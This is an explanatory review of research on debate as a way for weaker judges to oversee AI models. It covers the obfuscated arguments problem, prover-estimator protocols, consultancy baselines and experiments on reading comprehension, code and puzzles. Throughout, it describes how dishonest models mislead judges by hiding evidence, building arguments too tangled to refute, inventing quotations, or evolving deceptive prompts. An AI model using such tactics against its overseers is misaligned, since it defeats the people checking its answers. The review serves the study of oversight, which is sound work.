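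Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and named different digits, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. The honest debater won slightly more often when it moved second (90.4%) than when it moved first (87.4%). Having the debaters speak simultaneously, or running each debate in both orders, removes this asymmetry. The debaters could not fake a pixel, just as debaters in the later reading experiments could not fake a verified quotation.

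Each step of the argument can fail with real judges and models. A judge who already believes the false answer may dismiss a sound refutation. Many questions require weighing several pieces of evidence, but a debate follows one line of argument. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying if both models became honest and lost the ability to expose lies, because lying would then be rewarded again.

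### Arguments too tangled to refute

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic problem, which they had seen in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could only say that some step was probably wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge hears much the same thing in both cases. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

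Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians knew was not prime although they did not know its factors. A liar arguing that it is prime can pick a number X and claim first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and second that it has none above X. A standard test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, but the honest debater would need to know where the factors lie to say which claim is wrong.

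A judge might see through this trick, because the honest proof is much easier to check. Barnes and Christiano found no such clue in the physics arguments. They describe a general recipe for such arguments, in which the liar picks a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The liar argues that the subclaim implies the false answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

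There is little room for this when the question is whether one sentence matches one short report, because a debater can quote the decisive passage. Fifty drug trials with different doses, designs and statistical adjustments leave much more room for it when the question is whether the drug works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge the remaining question directly. If the prover has hidden an error so well that it cannot find the error itself, it does not know which estimates are wrong, so its challenges succeed no more often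 than chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, keep the prover's success rate this low without much more computing power than the prover.

The protocol accepts a true claim only if the prover can find a stable argument for it, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A proof with 100 independent steps, all of which must be right, has a 37% chance of being sound if each step is 99% certain, and a 90% chance if each is 99.9% certain. An estimator could therefore doubt each step only slightly and still reject the proof. Honest provers who have only fragile arguments lose as a result, but dishonest provers do not gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety.

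How much usefulness the protocol loses depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) leave as an open question in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples from the original physics debates and cannot accept proofs in which every step must be right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent again picks a subclaim to challenge, but may instead object that the argument is too fragile. If that objection is right, the other side loses. Suppose both sides accept that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the debater is wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. If the opponent picks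 one of the supposedly supporting papers at random, the chance of exposing a false statement is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. Ten such picks would expose at least one about 94% of the time. If the debater had instead said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false statement could make the conclusion wrong. The opponent might have to check all 50 papers to find it, so the rules allow the objection that this argument is too fragile.

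If the papers rest on further claims, the chance of reaching a false claim shrinks with each level, to 1/64 after three levels in this example. This is still far better than checking 99³ (about 970,000) claims one by one. Li and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgements comes from asking people for them. Debate would therefore need further assumptions about how people judge to handle more fragile arguments.

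None of these proofs shows that ordinary training will produce honest debaters. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, and the models settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. But they used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

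### The dispute over the baseline

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use of a chatbot. But a chatbot normally chooses its own answer, which makes ordinary use open consultancy, while many experiments have used assigned consultancy, where the answer is chosen for the consultant.

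Whether the consultant is assigned its answer or chooses it makes a large difference to the judge's score. Under assigned consultancy, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%. If the consultant chooses its answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores 90% without doing any oversight. In a debate between assigned opposites, the judge can't believe both sides, and a judge who can't tell which argument is better scores 50%.

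Critics therefore consider assigned consultancy too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed it on every task they tried, but they say it is probably a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that such a result amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

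The case for assigned consultancy is that it shows what happens when the adviser is wrong or dishonest. Kenton and colleagues use it to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. One of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments defended the even split in a reply to a critic, explaining that the aim was to measure how much useful information each method gives the judge, which is easiest when every method starts from 50%. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, only ten questions in a hundred show whether the judge can catch an error.

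The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking, as a calculation shows. The calculation assumes that the judge reacts to an argument the same way whether the consultant chose its answer or was assigned it.

| Judge believes | Score, assigned consultancy | Score, open consultancy (consultant 90% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Every argument | 50% | 90% |
| 80% of right arguments, 50% of wrong ones | 65% | 77% |
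| 95% of right arguments, 50% of wrong ones | 72.5% | 90.5% |

Under open consultancy, the second judge catches half of the consultant's errors but scores 13 points less than the judge who believes everything, because it also rejects 18 right answers in every hundred questions. The assigned score is the judge's balanced accuracy at telling right arguments from wrong ones, and the open score is ordinary accuracy. The open score is more relevant to someone who trusts the model and wants as many correct answers as possible. Someone who doubts the model learns more from the assigned score, though it may mislead if the model's own errors are more or less convincing than those it defends on instruction.

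Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that open consultancy can be a good way to use a model that may be trying to deceive. His version trains the consultant to be as convincing as possible, then takes the answer it chooses as final. If true answers are easier to argue for, even a deceptive model earns more reward by choosing them. Assigned consultancy lacks this effect because the model cannot choose which answer to argue for.

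Roger also describes cases where open consultancy would outperform debate. In one, a judge finds true arguments slightly more convincing on average, but is so erratic that the true side wins only 52% of debates. A consultant that cannot predict the judge's errors does best by always choosing the true answer, so its answers would all be right. Roger admits that the assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, including the assumption that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge also sees the opposing one.

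A critic replying to Roger objected to that assumption, arguing that a model can write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one might accept either. In a debate the judge has to compare them. If false arguments are more convincing than true ones when heard alone, training would push an open consultant towards the false answer. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable models, but said only experiments can show when the exchange of arguments starts to matter.

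The researcher who defended the even split also argued, and Roger agreed, that open consultancy should be compared with debate in which the model chooses its answer, because a model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. Elasky and colleagues compare their proposer-critic debates with open consultancy for a similar reason. Debate gave better verdicts for three of their five pairs of models.

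Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want to know whether a protocol rewards honesty, so they would measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood, instead of scoring the judge's accuracy. Their agent score difference is log p(true) − log p(false), where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that.

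If a judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge who believes every consultant completely, however often the consultant is right. In a simultaneous debate between identical models, the two probabilities come from the same transcript and must add up to 1, so a judge who gives the true answer 0.8 gives the false one 0.2, and the difference is about 1.39.

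Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and several stronger models arguing, some of which had a calculator. Debate rewarded truthfulness most. Consultancy did worse than rewarding a model for agreeing with what the judge already believed, or letting the judge read one argument without asking questions. They suspect that conversing with the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. Neither the number of turns nor the choice between simultaneous and sequential debate made a significant difference. The experimenters told the models to argue for false answers, so the measure is informative only if models that lie on instruction argue much like models that lie to serve their own goals.

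## Does debate beat consultancy when the judge cannot read the source?

Much of the evidence for debate comes from questions about stories that the judge has not read. The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts, mostly science fiction, of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. People who had read the whole text wrote the questions. Five other readers then had 45 seconds each to find the answer by skimming or searching the text. A question counts as hard if most of these readers got it wrong but readers with unlimited time got it right. About half the questions are hard, and people who had read the texts judged that 81% of those need at least a long paragraph or two of context.

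For a debate, experimenters keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters can read the story, while the judge sees only their arguments and short verified quotations.

The judge of a QuALITY debate is in a similar position to someone who receives the one-sentence summary of the clinical trial without the report. Both must decide whether a text supports a claim by listening to models that have read it. The QuALITY stories are invented, so knowledge of the world helps little, and the task tests factual consistency rather than factuality. But the judge knows that exactly one of two answers is right, whereas a summary can contain any number of errors, and its reader has no correct version of each sentence to compare it with.

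### Early debates that did not help

The first experiments made the story hard to read instead of hiding it. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three supporting quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question to skim the story and read any quotations or arguments they were given. On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

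The writers had worked separately, so neither had responded to the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgement. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. When judges were strongly encouraged to abstain if unsure, the small drop disappeared, and about 13% of answers were wrong whether or not the judges saw arguments.

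These results are weak evidence about judges who cannot read the source. The judges here had five minutes and could use the quotations to look up the relevant part of the story, so the arguments had less to add. The judges also could not ask questions or extend an exchange that had left them unsure.

### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge and let the judge decide when to stop. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotation. In assigned consultancy, the single consultant had twice as much space.

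Judges stated a probability for each answer after every round. Their score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who gave the right answer 80% after two extra rounds scored −0.42, while one who gave it 50% and requested no extra rounds scored −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

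Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at both roles. In debates it quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and it seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments. In consultancies, judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), so consultancy looked safe mainly because GPT-4 lied badly. Michael and colleagues expected more skilled models to widen the gap between the two methods, as skilled people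 had.

### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues tested this a few months later with GPT-4 Turbo, using the three-round format described earlier. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive. In the main experiment with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Judges in both studies saw only the parts of the story that the debaters or consultants quoted.

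| Debaters or consultants | Judge | Debate | Assigned consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 60% for people without help comes from a separate run on 24 questions, so the comparison with 88% is approximate. Some answers can also be guessed without the story. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, found that a model judge chose the right one of two QuALITY answers 67% of the time from the question and options alone. Its accuracy rose to 73% when it read one argument for each side, with verified quotations, and to 78% when it had also had some training. Radhakrishnan selected the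 questions at random rather than using only hard ones.

Consultancy barely improved the accuracy of the model judge in the table over no help, while debate improved it greatly. The same judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story. In a larger run of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the full text, and stronger judge models gained more from debate than weaker ones.

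Letting human judges ask questions between rounds did not improve their accuracy in debates. The researchers found this surprising, because a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

### How judges go wrong

Both groups read the transcripts of cases that human judges got wrong and looked for the causes. An error could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

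| Cause of the error | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a lying consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side chose its evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge missed clear evidence or a clear argument | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not answer its opponent | – | 21% | – | 26% |

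In consultancy, the judge often suspected that something was missing but could not get the consultant to reveal it. Khan and colleagues point out that when no contrary evidence appears, the judge cannot tell an honest consultant, who has none to show, from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

Errors in debate more often came from an honest debater who failed to find or use the best passage. This kind of failure is more hopeful because a better debater should make it less often, while a better consultant would hide evidence more skilfully. Judges were also partly to blame. In a quarter of the wrongly decided debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

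Debate also improved calibration. In the experiment with human debaters, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points for debate and 17 for consultancy. But when judges reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident in debates, which is safer than overconfidence. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Model judges reading the same transcripts were overconfident.

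Taking several verdicts on each question helped debate more than consultancy when the judge was a model. A majority vote over three verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo cut its errors in debates by 19%, but additional votes slightly lowered its accuracy in consultancies. A judge that has heard only the case for a wrong answer tends to make the same mistake each time, and voting cannot correct that. Pooling the verdicts of up to six human judges, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

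### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

If debate works as its inventors hoped, making debaters better at winning should also make verdicts more accurate. To test this, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, varying how much the debaters' arguments were selected and revised, and held a tournament between them. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time. The ratings depend only on whom the judge believed, so they require no answer key.

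Then each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge chose the right answer. More persuasive debaters argued better for either answer, but their skill helped them more when they defended the right one. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so choosing the most convincing of 16 attempts mostly improved the arguments for wrong answers. In a debate, the opponent can challenge those arguments by quoting the story.

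However, the more persuasive debaters were better at using evidence, not just more eloquent. The largest differences in rating were between language models, and the better models were also better at finding evidence. Within each model, selecting arguments for persuasiveness increased the number of verified quotations. The experiment therefore shows that judges were more accurate when debaters won partly by quoting the text correctly, but it does not show that rhetorical skill alone would have the same effect.

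Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters increased accuracy only modestly, and Radhakrishnan found no strong effect. Dan Valentine, who had worked on the experiments with Khan, said in 2024 that the result had been tested only on QuALITY and that he would like to see it repeated elsewhere.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset with Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers evolved the instructions that tell a debater how to argue, keeping the half that won the most debates in each of 20 generations. The instructions' Elo ratings correlated strongly (0.89) with the judge's accuracy on new questions. But this figure comes from the smallest model and only ten questions, and the instructions included a group the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. In one run, instructions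 to deceive overtook instructions to argue rationally in the last two generations.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many models as judges and debaters. On QuALITY and two of the three other datasets, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is reassuring about the risk of persuasive models overwhelming a judge, although it doesn't reproduce the gain from stronger debaters.

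Neither of these newer studies included consultancy, so they cannot show whether debate's lead has changed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did find that debate worked better than consultancy, but it used real factual claims, on which judges may already have opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, but deliberately relies on an ability gap instead of hidden information.

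### Is it the argument or the evidence?

Judges in these experiments start out knowing nothing about the story. Debaters could help by reasoning about the evidence or simply by showing it to the judge, and several results suggest that much of the gain comes from showing it.

Khan and colleagues tested the effects of arguments and quotations by letting GPT-4 Turbo debaters give only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate, because free text gave the side defending the wrong answer more room to mislead. The same was true of consultancy. They did not test human judges this way, but 81% of the 16 who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues had also found that quotations helped crowdworkers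 and arguments did not.

Debate's advantage over consultancy seems to depend on who chooses the passages the judge sees. A lone consultant defending a false answer can leave out the one sentence that would expose it. The amount of text quoted cannot explain the advantage, because Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and their debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with debate.

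If so, double consultancy, where the opposing models do not reply to each other, should work nearly as well as debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared the two in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using models trained on QuALITY.

| Judge's accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two opposing consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
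| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, adding a second consultant accounted for almost all of debate's advantage. On the harder ones it accounted for a little over half, so rebuttal may also have helped. One-turn debates were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues likewise found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that weaker judges became less accurate in longer debates.

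In the trial example, replies would add little once the second model had quoted the whole sentence about the high-dose group. A second consultant is less useful when the judge already has all the material. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant on programming problems that the judge could read in full, verdicts did not improve and sometimes got worse.

The main difficulty in checking factual consistency is getting the right passage to the judge, so this explanation does not make debate less useful for that task. But it does suggest an alternative that takes less compute, which is to ask one model for the best quotations supporting a claim and another for the best quotations against it.

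### When the judge cannot trust or find a quotation

Verification matters because a debater could otherwise invent evidence. A debater defending the trial summary might "quote" a sentence saying that pain fell in every dose group. The opponent could call this a fabrication, but the judge would have no way to check which model was right. For this reason, Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Their model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, even after being told not to.

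The right answer can also be hard to demonstrate with quotations, as it was in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The same difficulty is likely to arise when a summary makes a claim that its source does not contain. If the summary said that regulators had approved the drug, and the report never mentioned approval, the opponent would have no sentence to quote. It could only challenge the other model to quote a sentence supporting the claim, and the judge would have to treat a failure to do so as evidence against the claim.

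A little verification can also do harm. In one small experiment, debaters could read page-long descriptions of three invented continents, but the judge could not. Instead of seeing verified quotations, the judge could check a limited number of statements with another model, which had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The debaters were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and the table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

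| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The last row is based on only 39 debates, and the others on 318 each. Most of the larger judge's new mistakes came from wrong answers by the checking model. In one case, the judge had the checker verify whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed", but the checker answered "no". The judge's confidence in the honest debater then fell. The smaller judge more often had the checker verify a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and became more confident in that debater when the checker confirmed it.

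The low error rates without any checks do not show that verification is unnecessary. The experiment did not measure how often the judges could pick the right answer without a debate, and the dishonest debaters may have been unconvincing. The increase after one or two checks is more informative, because the judges saw the same debates each time. Likewise, a judge who confirmed a quotation about the 240 patients would learn nothing about which of them improved.

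## Does debate help a weaker model judge who can see the whole problem?

In the reading experiments, debate helped mainly by showing the judge passages from a text the judge could not read. A judge who already has a full clinical trial report, but has overlooked the word "only" in it, needs an argument that points out the mistake.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024, using 128 questions sampled from each of nine sets. Each question had one right and one wrong answer to choose from. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a GPQA science question. Five sets had no such text and covered school mathematics, logic, exam subjects, common misconceptions, and the GPQA questions without the explanations. The ninth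 set combined questions with images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. These models are long out of date, but the differences between the judges are still informative. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three kinds of task. The results were mixed when debate was compared with direct answering, where the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

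| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

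Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. The two judges in between are therefore the best test of oversight, and they gained little or nothing from debate when they could see the whole problem. Debate did help on the questions with a hidden text, but every judge did even better when it was given the text. So a judge that can read the trial report should get the report rather than a debate about it.

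The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, none of which involved a hidden text. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in six the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that weaker model judges with prior beliefs also failed to make use of debates.

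Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges may have relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also suspect that developers train models to answer questions directly far more often than to judge arguments, so training them to judge might make debate more useful.

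### When the arguing model picks its own answer

In the experiments above, Kenton and colleagues assigned each model the answer it argued for. To study open consultancy and open debate, they reused only the transcripts in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

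In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about as often when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge was much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers, but it also rejected more of the right ones. Because most answers were right, this could lower accuracy overall. Open consultancy was more accurate overall on the questions with a hidden text. On the other questions, the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge, but weaker judges did worse with debate.

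The better method therefore depends on which error does more harm. Kenton and colleagues care most about catching wrong answers, which training would otherwise reinforce. They also found that judges were worse at rejecting a wrong answer when it was the consultant's own than when the consultant had been assigned to defend it, probably because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, assigned consultancy underestimates how often a model's own errors would get past the judge.

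### Debates about code and puzzles

Kenton and colleagues suggested also trying open debates in which both debaters were free to choose, even if they chose the same answer.

Elasky and Nakasako tested this in February 2026, with mostly negative results. They had GPT-5-nano judge GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judge Qwen3-8B, on Python tasks and ARC-AGI puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. Judges who saw the proposed answers without any arguments usually did at least as well. The worst results came from Python tasks on which both GPT-5-mini debaters had written faulty programs. On these, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after double consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that the judge, seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections, concluded that one of them must be right.

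The researchers later blamed much of this on the Python tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the marking program accepted only nine, so a judge who approved a correct series would have been scored as wrong. Faulty Python tasks cannot explain all of debate's 11 defeats, because at least three were on the puzzles.

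Elasky and colleagues' next study used stronger models and more reliable tests. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it exactly to a new grid. On their own, the five arguing models solved between 61% and 74% of their tasks. The judges solved between 52% and 65% of the programming problems, but only 13% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 29% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the puzzles.

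The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. In open consultancy, it also read the proposer's defence. In debate, it read speeches by the proposer and by a critic, which was free to agree with the proposer. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about the experiments.

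| Arguing model and judge | Task | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
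| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points (0.140) for the larger Qwen pair, 14.0 for the Gemini pair and 15.7 for the Claude pair. The size of the Gemini and Claude gains is uncertain because they come from only 120 puzzles; the 95% confidence interval for the Claude pair runs from 6 to 26 points. The other two pairs showed no significant change, and the experiment would probably have detected a gain of more than 3 to 5 points.

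Most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting wrong answers. Wrong approvals fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for the Gemini pair, from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Claude pair and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair. Wrong rejections stayed below 4%.

When the judge in the Claude pair, Opus 4.5, saw only the proposed grid, 16.0% of its verdicts were wrong approvals and 21.0% were wrong rejections. Reading the proposer's defence made it more willing to approve any answer, so wrong rejections fell to 2.5% but wrong approvals rose to 27.7%. Adding a critic to the exchange reduced wrong approvals to 18.5% and wrong rejections to 0.8%.

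In one programming problem, a critic helped the larger Qwen pair's judge catch a bug that it missed without one. The program had to build a tree, a structure in which each point branches into others, with n points and branch sizes that added up to a requested total, or report that no such tree existed. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program refused only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement, found that they came out right and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a new test with three points and a requested total of 3. The program accepted that total even though the minimum for three points is 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

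### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of simply trusting them.

The three pairs that gained all had a larger gap in ability between critic and judge than the two that didn't. The critic's macro-F1, calculated from the published verdict counts, was roughly 12 to 19 points higher than the judge's in those three pairs, 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair. The arguing models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that difference alone doesn't explain why only three gained.

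The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts to find out whether judges checked the critic's claims. In the three pairs that gained, judges did some checking of their own in 88% to 100% of these cases, under both consultancy and full debate. In the other two pairs, the rate fell when a critic took part, from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the large drop for gpt-oss-20B.

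In one of the gpt-oss debates, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The right output was 1, but the program printed 4. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence.

There is less evidence that debate works because of the judge's checking. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 was within about 3 points of the critic's, so copying the critic's verdict every time would have worked about as well. When the critic was wrong, the larger Qwen pair's judge was usually wrong too, and its recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because questions that mislead the critic tend to be hard for the judge as well. But Elasky and colleagues say in their post that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

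Five pairs are too few to establish the proposed rule, which the researchers call a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the results don't show what happens when only one holds. The three pairs that gained also contained the most capable models, so general ability might explain the results just as well.

Experiments on mathematics, added in June, show that open consultancy can be a weak baseline. The gpt-oss pair gained nothing from debate on code, but on 721 mathematics problems its macro-F1 rose from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate. The same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so the proposer's defence had lowered its score and adding a critic only restored most of the loss. The larger Qwen pair did benefit from debate, scoring 0.641 with the answer alone, 0.535 with consultancy and 0.690 with debate.

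### A better judge needs the critic less

If debate works by giving the judge a better critic's assessment, it should help less as the judge improves. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems. They reused the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, but had Qwen3.5-122B judge them instead of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. They also tried simpler instructions for both judges.

| Judge and instructions | Open consultancy | Full debate | Gain from debate |
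|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
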